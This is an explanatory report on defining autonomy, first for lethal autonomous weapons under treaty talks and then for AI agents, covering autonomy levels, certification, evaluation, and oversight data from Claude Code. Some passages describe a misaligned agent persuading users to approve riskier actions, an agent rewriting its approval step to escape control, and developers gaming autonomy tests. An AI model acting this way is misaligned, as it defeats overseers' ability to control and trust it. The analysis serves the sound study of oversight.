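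A definition this wide would be a poor basis for a total ban, because few navies would give up the guns that protect their ships. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) instead proposes banning only the autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. It contrasts these with a bus that carries soldiers for a while, which is a lawful target only while the army is using it. By the time an autonomous weapon strikes, the bus may be carrying civilians again. A tank is much less likely to be put to civilian use. Under this approach, the definition only decides which weapons the rules cover, and the rules separate the more dangerous uses from the less dangerous ones.

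### Britain's and China's higher bars

Britain used to have a much more demanding definition. Doctrine published by its Ministry of Defence in 2017 required an autonomous system to be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing between courses of action to bring about the result its commander wanted. A system that followed predefined rules was only "automated". The doctrine defined autonomy by capability and said that human oversight might still be present.

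The ministry also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and didn't intend to develop any. This promise was easy to make because the ministry's definition covered only weapons that it thought didn't exist and might never exist. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those of other governments, and Britain no longer uses it.

The distinction was reasonable in that engineers who know the rules a machine follows can predict what it will do, though not necessarily the consequences. A munition that attacks every radar of a certain type follows a simple rule, but it will attack one on the roof of a hospital too. "Understanding" is also hard to test. A drone that meets the British standard is easier to imagine than it was in 2017, because AI agents now turn general instructions into plans, but its makers could always deny that it really understood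 anything.

China took a different route to a narrow definition. In a paper for the talks in 2018, it listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It is powerful enough to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns from its environment, and its abilities can grow beyond what people expected.

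The second and third items are about oversight, the fourth is about the weapon's effects, and the last is about capability. In 2022 China used a very similar list to describe "unacceptable" weapons that it said countries should prohibit. It considered other autonomous weapons acceptable as long as they stayed under human control.

### Three weapons under three definitions

The first of three weapons is a ship's gun that tracks incoming missiles and fires at anything whose speed and course match a missile's. The crew can switch it off. The second is a loitering munition like Israel's Harpy, which dives onto radar transmitters. The version considered here has no radio link, so nobody can recall it. The third is a hypothetical drone that receives the order "keep supplies out of the town", works out for itself what to attack, and changes its methods as it learns. It can distinguish military lorries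 from civilian ones, and it obeys a command to stop.

| Definition | Missile-defence gun | Radar-seeking munition | Self-learning drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Britain, 2017 | Not autonomous, because it follows fixed rules | Not autonomous, because it follows fixed rules | Autonomous, if it really understands the order |
| China, 2018 | Not autonomous: the crew can stop it, it is selective, and it doesn't learn | Not autonomous: it is selective and doesn't learn | Not autonomous: it is selective and people can stop it |

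China's definition excludes even the science-fiction drone. It also excludes the radar-seeking munition, which flies alone and can't be recalled, because that weapon meets only three of the five conditions.

Adding a condition to a definition with "and" can only shrink the category. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the weapons the ICRC calls autonomous is impossible to stop, one in ten is indiscriminate, one in ten learns in unexpected ways, and these features are unrelated. Only one in a thousand of those weapons would have all three. The real number is probably zero, since no army wants a weapon that can't be stopped and can't tell its own soldiers from the enemy's. The laws of war already forbid inherently indiscriminate weapons, so a ban limited to weapons with all three features would add very little to existing law.

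China's list is also easy to evade. A company that managed to build a weapon with all five features could remove it from the category by adding a stop command, even if the weapon would normally be out of radio range by the time anyone wanted to send the command. The British test is harder to evade in this way, but it doesn't reliably identify the riskier weapons. A drone that understands what its commander wants may be less likely to hit the wrong target than one that attacks any hot engine, yet only the first would count as autonomous.

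### Meaningful human control

Some participants in the talks have tried to avoid the argument about machines by asking what people must do. They most often use the phrase "meaningful human control", which Richard Moyes coined, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*. Moyes works at Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires countries to check whether new weapons are legal.

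Article 36 started from two cases that it expected nearly everyone to reject. One is a machine that uses force with no human control. The other is a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without knowing what is going on. The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is meant to exclude the second case, where oversight is only nominal.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", which they called tracking and tracing.

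Tracking means the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Suppose a commander wants to destroy ammunition lorries but spare ambulances. A drone that classifies both as "large vehicle, engine running" doesn't track the commander's reasons, even if it hits only lorries by luck.

Tracing means that someone involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for what it does. A badly trained conscript who launches a drone may not meet this condition. If the engineers didn't foresee how the army would use the drone and the commander didn't know its limits, there may be no one who meets it.

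Neither condition requires a human to approve each attack. A missile-defence gun might satisfy both if it reliably fires only at missiles and a trained officer decides when to switch it on. A weapon that needs approval for each attack could fail both if the approver can't judge the proposed attack. Meaningful human control is therefore closer to a standard for how well oversight works than to another type of oversight alongside control, approval, monitoring and audit.

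Critics say the phrase is too vague to enforce. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, Cook calls it useless and possibly harmful unless someone specifies what it means in practice. An inspector can't tell from examining a drone whether its operator thought carefully, and two governments can sign the same promise but mean different things by it.

Cook proposes refining the standard with a test based on time, geography and "discernment". Time and geography are at least measurable, and they can make a large difference. Suppose that a civilian vehicle the drone would mistake for a tank turns up, on average, once for every 50 hours that the drone watches one square kilometre. A drone that searches two square kilometres for half an hour has about a 2% chance of encountering one. A drone that watches 100 square kilometres for ten hours would encounter about 20.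 The Red Cross definition puts both drones in the same class because no one approves their targets.

This addresses the complaint about vagueness well, but it only partly addresses the complaint about verification, because the flight records that would show whether a drone stayed within its limits belong to the military that launched it.

### The text of September 2026

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva has done most of the detailed work. From 2024 to 2026 it spent 30 days in formal meetings, chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, drafting "elements" that might go into a future agreement.

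The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was close to the Red Cross definition. It described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. All three example weapons fit this description. The draft also specified that a weapon isn't excluded from the definition because a person set the parameters of its targets. That would help with Tan's example of the scattered tanks, because telling drones which model of tank to look for wouldn't make them less autonomous.

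The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, quotes the definition in paragraph 25. The definition now covers weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" while nobody operating the system intervenes.

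The first change may widen the category. Under the older wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery wasn't part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. The chair said the new wording means the same thing. EJIL: Talk! doubts this, because sensors, software and weapons can operate together in loose networks that change from one attack to the next. Equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon might then need a legal review. One advantage of the looser wording is that it should also cover a program on a server that selects targets for drones, which the Pentagon's definition arguably misses.

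The second change may narrow the definition. The December draft explicitly included weapons that can be used merely to injure people or destroy objects. Read by itself, the new sentence makes killing part of the definition. The radar-seeking munition would still qualify, because radars have crews. The missile-defence gun probably would too, since it could shoot down an aircraft with people inside. But a manufacturer might argue that a gun programmed to hit only missiles doesn't kill anyone.

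Neither version covers software that recommends targets to a person who makes the decision. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, made this point about an earlier draft, citing the decision-support systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Adding an approval step is therefore enough to take a weapon out of the category, even if the approver never rejects a target.

The December draft treated stopping and learning very differently from China's definition. It called on countries to ensure that they can deactivate an autonomous weapon in time, or that the weapon can disable itself, and that it can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention. It also called for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The draft still covers a weapon that has a stop button, while China's definition excludes it, so countries would have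 much less to gain from adding a token safeguard under the draft.

The draft lost some of its content during the talks. The ICRC, which had never secured a ban on targeting people, complained in August that the draft no longer limited these weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. In the final week, the chair removed a paragraph about manufacturing and acquiring weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. He explained that some countries wouldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties they already had (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript).

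Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch also wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report fell short of the progress countries had made, but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Russia welcomed the report too, but its delegate said that existing law was enough and that each country should decide what form human control takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week.

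### The November 2026 conference

The experts' report couldn't bind any country. Only the convention's members could agree to binding rules, and they met for their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November. Support for a treaty had been growing. By the end of the experts' March session, more than 70 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

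Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account of the conference, though he favours a treaty and his account is unsympathetic to both countries. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over the following days the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on the morning of Saturday 21 November, the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the text.

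*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the countries agreed to keep talking until 2028. They haven't settled what the instrument will contain or whether it will be binding. Because they must draw it up by consensus, any country, including Russia or the United States, can still block it. In the meantime, the September definition creates no legal duties, and each government can keep using its own.

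Løvold concludes that countries serious about rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this when they went outside the same convention and wrote separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. Those treaties are much stricter than anything the consensus process produced, but the United States, Russia and China never joined them.

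## Five levels of AI agent autonomy based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for AI agents, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The levels are based on the different ways a user can be involved, such as doing part of the work, editing the agent's plan or answering its questions. A weapon's operator has fewer options and can do little more than choose a target, accept one, or call off the attack.

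The paper illustrates all five levels with the same agent and the same request. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate the computer it shares with its user. The user asks it to help them understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

### One research request at five levels

At Level 1, the user is an operator and plans the research. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when they click a button, and offers to complete the line when they start writing code to chart a dataset. Otherwise, it acts only when the user asks for help or accepts a suggestion.

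At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user hands over reading and summarising but keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent repeats the same search endlessly or cites papers that don't exist, the user can take over its work.

At Level 3 the user is a consultant and may no longer be able to take over or edit the agent's work directly, so they send comments instead. For example, they tell the agent to leave out the quantitative analysis until they have seen its research questions, and it rewrites the plan. The agent asks them which literature to explore further and whether its references look reliable. They can also pause the agent and have it redo a step.

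At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan but doesn't ask for comments. Before the agent starts, the user can list actions that need permission, such as logging in to a website. The agent picks datasets and methods by itself and returns to the user only when it is stuck or needs permission. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm a casual, bullet-pointed format, whereas a Level 3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report.

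At Level 5 the user is an observer. The agent produces the whole report, including the code and charts, and works around anything that blocks it. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but they can't answer a question or correct a mistake.

| Level | Who directs the work | What needs the user's consent | Examples in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | User | Every action | Microsoft Copilot |
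| 2: Collaborator | User and agent, and the user can take over | The shared plan | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3: Consultant | Agent, with the user's advice | The plan and changes of direction | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4: Approver | Agent | Selected actions | Devin, Manus |
| 5: Observer | Agent | Nothing | The AI Scientist |

The levels mostly describe how much control and approval the user gives up. Monitoring and audit vary within a level. At Level 5, one user might watch the log live, ready to use the off-switch, while another never opens the log.

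*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a later paper, adapts the five levels for public authorities. It also changes the meaning of the top level, Level 5, by letting the person intervene. In its example, a supervisor reviews exceptions that automated compliance checks have flagged. A supervisor who can correct those exceptions has more influence than Feng and colleagues' observer, so two agents with quite different oversight could both be called "Level 5".

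Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They suggest possible exceptions for sealed environments, such as simulations, and for material so complex that a user's interventions would introduce errors.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that the framework treats autonomy as a choice of user interface for particular tasks, and so misses sustained self-directed behaviour. The objection is fair. The framework starts from a request, so it is little help in describing an agent that finds work nobody asked for.

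### The levels applied to 30 products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the levels to describe 30 prominent agent products. One of the researchers also co-wrote the original framework, so the index isn't independent support for it. The researchers worked from public documents, demonstrations and developers' corrections, and didn't test how the agents behaved.

They placed the main chat assistants at Levels 1 to 3, because these stop after each set of actions and wait for another message. They placed browser agents at Levels 4 and 5. Perplexity's Comet, for instance, is hard to steer between receiving a request and finishing it. They rated business platforms at Level 1 or 2 while an employee designs an agent with the platform's help, but the finished agent often runs at Levels 3 to 5, and an incoming email may start it with nobody involved.

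A level describes one configuration of an agent, much as an SAE level describes one feature of a car, so a single product can span several levels. Staufer and colleagues note that the same chat window may answer a question at Level 1 and act on websites at Level 4, so users may not realise which requests have consequences outside the chat. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but those that start automatically can run without it.

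Feng and colleagues require an emergency off-switch at Level 5, the highest level of their scale. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. Four others, including Breeze and IBM's watsonx, act autonomously but had no documented stop option. These four may have an undocumented one. If they don't, they can run with less oversight than Level 5 requires.

### Autonomy certificates

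Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The process would have five steps:

1. The developer writes an "autonomy case", which sets out evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. It also gives the outside body a working copy of the agent for private testing.
2. The outside body runs its own tests. It could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.
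3. If the agent behaves as the case claims, the body issues a certificate for that level. Otherwise it asks for a revised agent or a revised case.
4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's technical details, where other developers and other agents can read it.
5. If the agent's model, instructions, tools or environment change, the developer has to renew the certificate by repeating the process, although minor updates may go through faster.

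If a developer adds a database-editing tool to a research agent with a Level 3 certificate, the original tests won't have checked whether the agent consults its user about database edits. Moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could also create situations the tests didn't cover, because the agent and user would have new ways to divide the work.

Carmakers assign their own SAE levels, so an outside test would be an improvement. But the certifier would check how the agent involves its user, whereas a British minister must decide whether a self-driving car is safe. An agent that gives bad financial advice could keep its Level 2 certificate as long as it collaborated properly with its user. Feng and colleagues suggest including the autonomy case in a broader safety case, which would have to address the quality of the advice.

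Renewal could also be slow. If a company updated its model every month and renewal took six weeks, its agent would rarely have a valid certificate. *Soei* (2026) proposes a faster arrangement for coding agents. An agent gets a level for one class of tasks when its test results meet a set standard. It automatically loses that level if later tests or evidence from real use fall short, for example after a model upgrade. The highest level, at which the agent merges and deploys code unattended, requires the most evidence.

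*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) similarly requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level. This rule doesn't establish that any particular number of scenarios is enough. Under both proposals, an agent has to qualify for a high level. Feng and colleagues' certificate limits the agent's level, and others can use it to decide which agents need stricter safety tests.

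A certifier would also have to account for user settings. At Level 4, users can choose which actions need their approval, and someone who removes every approval requirement has more or less created a Level 5 agent. The certifier could test the most permissive settings, or the developer could lock the settings.

### Assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts a set of tasks while a user stands by to help. The evaluator looks for the least user involvement the agent needs to reach a chosen success rate.

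In the first round, the user does nothing. If the agent reaches the threshold, it is Level 5. If it doesn't, the user approves or refuses the agent's actions in the second round and gives advice in the third. The user becomes more involved each round until the agent succeeds. The user also records the help they gave, and the evaluator uses this record to assign the level. Identifying a Level 1 agent takes five rounds, so an evaluator can save money by starting at the level they expect.

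The scores below are invented. They compare an agent before and after its developer upgrades the underlying model, with a threshold of 80%.

| User's involvement | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 83% |
| Approves or refuses actions | 61% | 85% |
| Gives advice | 82% | 90% |
| Shares the work | 91% | 94% |
| Directs the work | 96% | 97% |

The original agent first reaches 80% when the user gives advice, so it is Level 3. The upgraded agent reaches 80% alone, so it is Level 5. With a 90% threshold, the original agent would have been Level 2 and the upgraded agent Level 3. Chance can also affect the level, because in a 50-task test, an agent that succeeds 78% of the time in the long run would still reach 80% in more than four runs out of ten.

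The upgrade moved the agent up two levels even if the developer left every approval prompt in place. This is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. *Defining AI Agents* distinguishes scales based on an agent's task performance from scales based on the user's role, and puts theirs in the second group, but their test would make it much more like a performance scale.

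They could reply that design still affects the result because the test measures the involvement an agent requests. An agent built to wait for permission would presumably stall in the first round, however capable it was. But the test would still give the wrong level to their own example of a capable agent that must consult its user before each action. That agent stalls when left alone and passes once somebody approves everything, so it reaches the threshold with Level 4 involvement. Their framework places an agent that needs approval before every action at Level 1. An evaluator who read the user's record might notice the constant requests and correct the rating, but then the success threshold wouldn't be determining the level.

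The test has the opposite problem with an unreliable agent that runs unattended. An agent that succeeds at 40% of its tasks and cannot accept help never reaches the threshold, so the test assigns it no level, even though its design is plainly Level 5. A regulator would particularly want to identify such an agent.

A developer could also game the test to get a low level. It could make the agent ask for a password it doesn't need, so that the agent fails without a user, and then remove the request after certification. The renewal rule forbids this, but somebody would have to notice the change.

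A certificate that sets a maximum level requires a different measurement. An evaluator could give the agent 1,000 opportunities to take actions that require consent and count how often it acts without asking. Ten violations would be a reason to refuse the certificate whether the agent completed 50% or 95% of its tasks. Assisted evaluation would still be useful for deciding how much help an agent needs, and a company that saw the first column of scores would have good reason not to let that agent work alone.

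### When the user is another AI

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI". In one of their examples, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user. An agent can therefore have a closely involved user, and so a low autonomy level, with no person involved in its work.

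A company might tell a managing agent to pay its suppliers and leave it to run unsupervised. The managing agent instructs a payment agent and approves each transfer. The payment agent is at Level 1 because its user, the managing agent, directs everything it does, but no person sees the invoices. If both agents run on the same model, a forged invoice that fools one may well fool the other.

The broad definition helps developers who combine agents, because they need to know how the agents will interact. A system made up only of Level 1 agents would make no progress because each would be waiting for instructions. An AI approver might also be better than a human one. The people in Yan's experiment let through a lot of overreach, and a program might let through less because it doesn't get bored. But a reader who sees in a safety case that an agent "consults its user" will probably assume the user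 is a person.

Other schemes have the same gap. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a level at which consequential actions require human approval "or equivalent external confirmation", which seems to allow another program to approve them. This is a realistic possibility, since *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) lists "agent-approving agents" among the practices at the frontier of software engineering.

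One solution is to rate the whole chain by what the nearest person does, which would make the company's payment system Level 5. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* comes close to this when it treats replacing a human worker with a sub-agent as an increase in autonomy. Zheng and colleagues likewise assess the capability of the combined system, because a group of agents may be able to do things that no single agent can.

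### One approval away from the same outcome

Feng and colleagues describe two agents that earn money, one at Level 4 because it needs a simple approval and one at Level 5 because it acts alone. They concede that the agents pose similar risks, which counts against using their own levels to rank risk, as well as against the company safety policies they criticise.

A Level 4 agent effectively operates at Level 5 if its user approves everything. Feng and colleagues recognise this and ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". They also raise the possibility that a misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its user doesn't share, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

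This matters once an organisation attaches consequences to the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses them to help sort agents into three risk tiers. An assessor selects the agent's level and scores it from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including human supervision, the reversibility of its actions and how many people a failure could affect. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, Levels 3 and 4 as medium and Level 5 as high. A single score of 3 also puts the agent in the high tier, so that averaging the scores cannot hide a serious danger.

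That rule deals quite well with the agent that needs only one approval to earn money. If the agent can carry out full transactions, it scores 3 for its authority to act and is high risk at any level. The rule treats Level 5 more crudely, since the unattended calculator agent is automatically high risk and must undergo controls such as third-party validation.

Developers can also game the boundary between Levels 4 and 5. Suppose an unattended agent files internal documents and scores no more than 2 on anything except supervision. Its developer can move it from the high tier to the medium one by adding an approval prompt, even if an employee accepts every request without reading it. Liu and colleagues tell organisations to reassess an agent when its capabilities, tools or deployment change, but it's unclear whether a user gradually ceasing to read the prompts would trigger a reassessment.

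Zheng and colleagues object that the five levels come with no method for assessing what an agent can do or what happens if it fails. They describe two deployed systems that ExxonMobil restricts because of the possible consequences of failure. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do this by itself, but employees supervise it because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The other answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. ExxonMobil allows it only to advise, because engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

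These decisions are sensible, and the consequences of failure justify them better than a scale of user roles could. But the central step in Zheng and colleagues' procedure is judging whether the risk is acceptable, and for this they rely on ExxonMobil's existing questionnaires. A company without a good way to make that judgment would still need one.

### Scoring an agent's code

Another approach is to read the agent's code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) does this for ten applications related to AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. It scores impact and oversight separately. Impact covers the actions an agent can take and the environment it can reach. Oversight covers how its steps fit together, whether it consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing. Each of these five attributes gets a low, middle or high autonomy score.

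Much of the scoring depends on settings. One AutoGen setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, continues until a person ends the run, or never asks. Another determines whether the agent's code runs in a container, a walled-off environment that protects the rest of the computer. An inspector can read these settings without running the agent, so the inspection takes few resources and can't cause an accident.

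Eight of the ten applications could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted a person. Separate scores for impact and oversight are useful because an application can rank high on one and low on the other. GPT-Academic always consulted its user but could run arbitrary code in an unrestricted environment. AutoTx never consulted its user, but it had only preset tools and worked inside a container. AutoTx ranks as more autonomous on a scale based on consultation, while GPT-Academic ranks higher on the two impact scores. Adding an approval step changes only the oversight score, so the agent's potential impact stays visible.

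Three researchers scored the applications and then agreed on the results. Their initial agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.65 for human consultation but only 0.30 for the actions an agent could take, partly because developers can add tools that don't appear in AutoGen's own settings. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness because they are central to the impact score.

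The code can also make oversight look better than it is. In AutoGen, an agent set to "always" ask for human input may continue after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues found two applications in which one sub-agent interacted with a person while the sub-agents that did the work ran without human involvement. One of the two still received the score for always consulting its user.

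Feng and colleagues consider code inspection a useful first step but say it can't capture how the user and agent interact. They are right that you can't tell from a setting whether a person reads the requests. Their assisted evaluation has a similar limitation, though, because a tester who has agreed to stand by and keep a record is likely to be more attentive than an ordinary user.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

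Feng and colleagues allow for Level 5 agents. But *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

Their scale is based on who determines what a program does. At the lowest level, an AI model produces text that doesn't affect the program's next step. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths a developer wrote, then selects tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

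Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. They argue that mistakes compound as an agent takes more steps. A model that misunderstands a request may pick the wrong tool, and acting on the result can make the mistake much worse. Greater access also increases the possible harm, since an agent that can spend money from a bank account can empty it. Below the top level, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent at the top level writes its own code, which might open a route to outsiders that developers hadn't foreseen.

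They accept that more autonomy can also bring more benefits, such as saving people time and helping with more tasks. But they found no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify the dangers, and they prefer agents that people keep some control over. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

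This is an argument based on earlier research and product descriptions. Mitchell and colleagues didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm, and one successful human check doesn't establish how often such checks succeed. Their claim is most convincing when applied to a single, otherwise unchanged agent, since removing a competent supervisor makes a harmful action more likely to go ahead. It is much weaker as a comparison between different systems. Waymo's driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers, and the calculator agent is less dangerous than a supervised agent with access to a bank account.

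The two scales also define full autonomy differently. A coding agent that writes and runs its own scripts but needs a person to approve each one fits Mitchell and colleagues' top level, while Feng and colleagues would put it at Level 1. An agent that sends thousands of emails overnight using a fixed set of tools, with nobody able to steer it, is Level 5 for Feng and colleagues but one step below the top for Mitchell and colleagues. A ban on the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale could therefore prohibit the supervised agent and allow the unsupervised one.

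Mitchell and colleagues partly answer this. Elsewhere they limit full autonomy to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude a coding agent in a secure container. They also warn that an agent with complete freedom to write code could override human control. If an agent can rewrite the program that asks for approval, the approval step offers little protection, and the agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale would be misleading.

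Some writers favour full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues cite arguments that it could help people understand intelligence or offset human error and irrationality. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), which builds on their analysis, discusses a moral case for fully autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. The paper objects that it is unclear whose laws the weapons would obey or how anyone would verify that they do so reliably.

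*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* accepts that people have fewer chances to correct a more autonomous agent, and to compensate, it proposes limiting what the agent can reach. One example is an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. The paper considers this design workable even under strict rules because the agent can't alter any official record. The remaining danger is that the agent overlooks a new law and an official who trusts the dashboard never finds out about it.

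## Approval and monitoring in Claude Code

Anthropic has published a lot of data on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, whereas arguments about approvers and observers usually rely on hypothetical agents. A programmer describes a task, and Claude reads files, edits code and runs commands on the programmer's computer until it finishes or needs help.

Claude Code originally had to ask the user before changing a file or running most commands, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains. By November 2026, a second AI model reviewed these actions by default instead of the user.

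### Six permission modes

Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, describes six settings that determine what Claude may do without asking.

| Mode | What Claude does without asking | Human oversight that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Little more than read files | Approval of most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Edits files in the project folder | Approval of most commands, and a check of the edits afterwards |
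| Plan | Researches the task and writes a plan | Approval of the plan |
| Don't ask | Only what the user's rules allow | Approval given in advance |
| Auto | Whatever the second model lets through | Approval of any actions the user has singled out, and monitoring if the user watches |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Monitoring, if the user watches |

Users can interrupt Claude while it works, and Claude Code saves transcripts that someone could audit later. The modes therefore differ mainly in how much approval they require. The user decides whether anyone monitors or audits the agent.

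### How users' oversight changed with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and the public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions. The API covers a wider range of agents, but there they could examine only single tool calls, such as one command or one message.

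Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work done between a user's message and Claude's next stop.

In Anthropic's explanation, people move from approval to monitoring as they gain experience. New users check each action before Claude takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

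This is plausible, but the two trends don't prove it. They are averages, so they don't show whether the extra interruptions happened in the automatically approved sessions. The study covered people who signed up since mid-September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions was a very heavy user and may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings pushed new users towards approval.

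Many interruptions also had little to do with preventing harm. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive in 17%. In another 7%, they had enough help to continue on their own.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 57% watched their agent's output and intervened when needed, but only 20% logged or audited its actions. Developers who gave agents more autonomy approved requests without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use any of the safeguards in the survey. The data were self-reported, and the sample wasn't representative.

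### Oversight on the public API

Of every 1,000 tool calls on the public API, about 730 appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and about eight appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures don't show whether people oversaw the irreversible actions, because anywhere from none to all eight could be among the roughly 270 calls with no apparent human involvement. "In the loop in some way" is also too broad to distinguish control from approval or monitoring.

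People were less involved in harder work. They had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Claude produced these labels because privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the data by hand. In their checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes saw involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound. However, Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review an agent's work after the tool call, so human oversight could look rarer than it is. The data also come from a single company, over-represent jobs with many steps, and mix real use with safety tests.

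Claude also scored calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for how independently the agent seemed to be acting. Automated checks on whether a computer system was running scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These examples show that some of the least supervised work is harmless, but Anthropic picked them from the extremes, so they don't show how closely autonomy and risk correlate overall.

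### The gap between capability and latitude

Anthropic concluded that people gave Claude less freedom than it could handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% was only about 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes the previous October. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models of the time, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

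Anthropic points out that the 45 minutes and the five hours measure different things. METR's five hours is the time a human would need for a task, which the model might finish much faster. METR also tested the model by itself, in a setting where mistakes had no consequences. In Claude Code, timing stops whenever Claude asks a question or the user interrupts.

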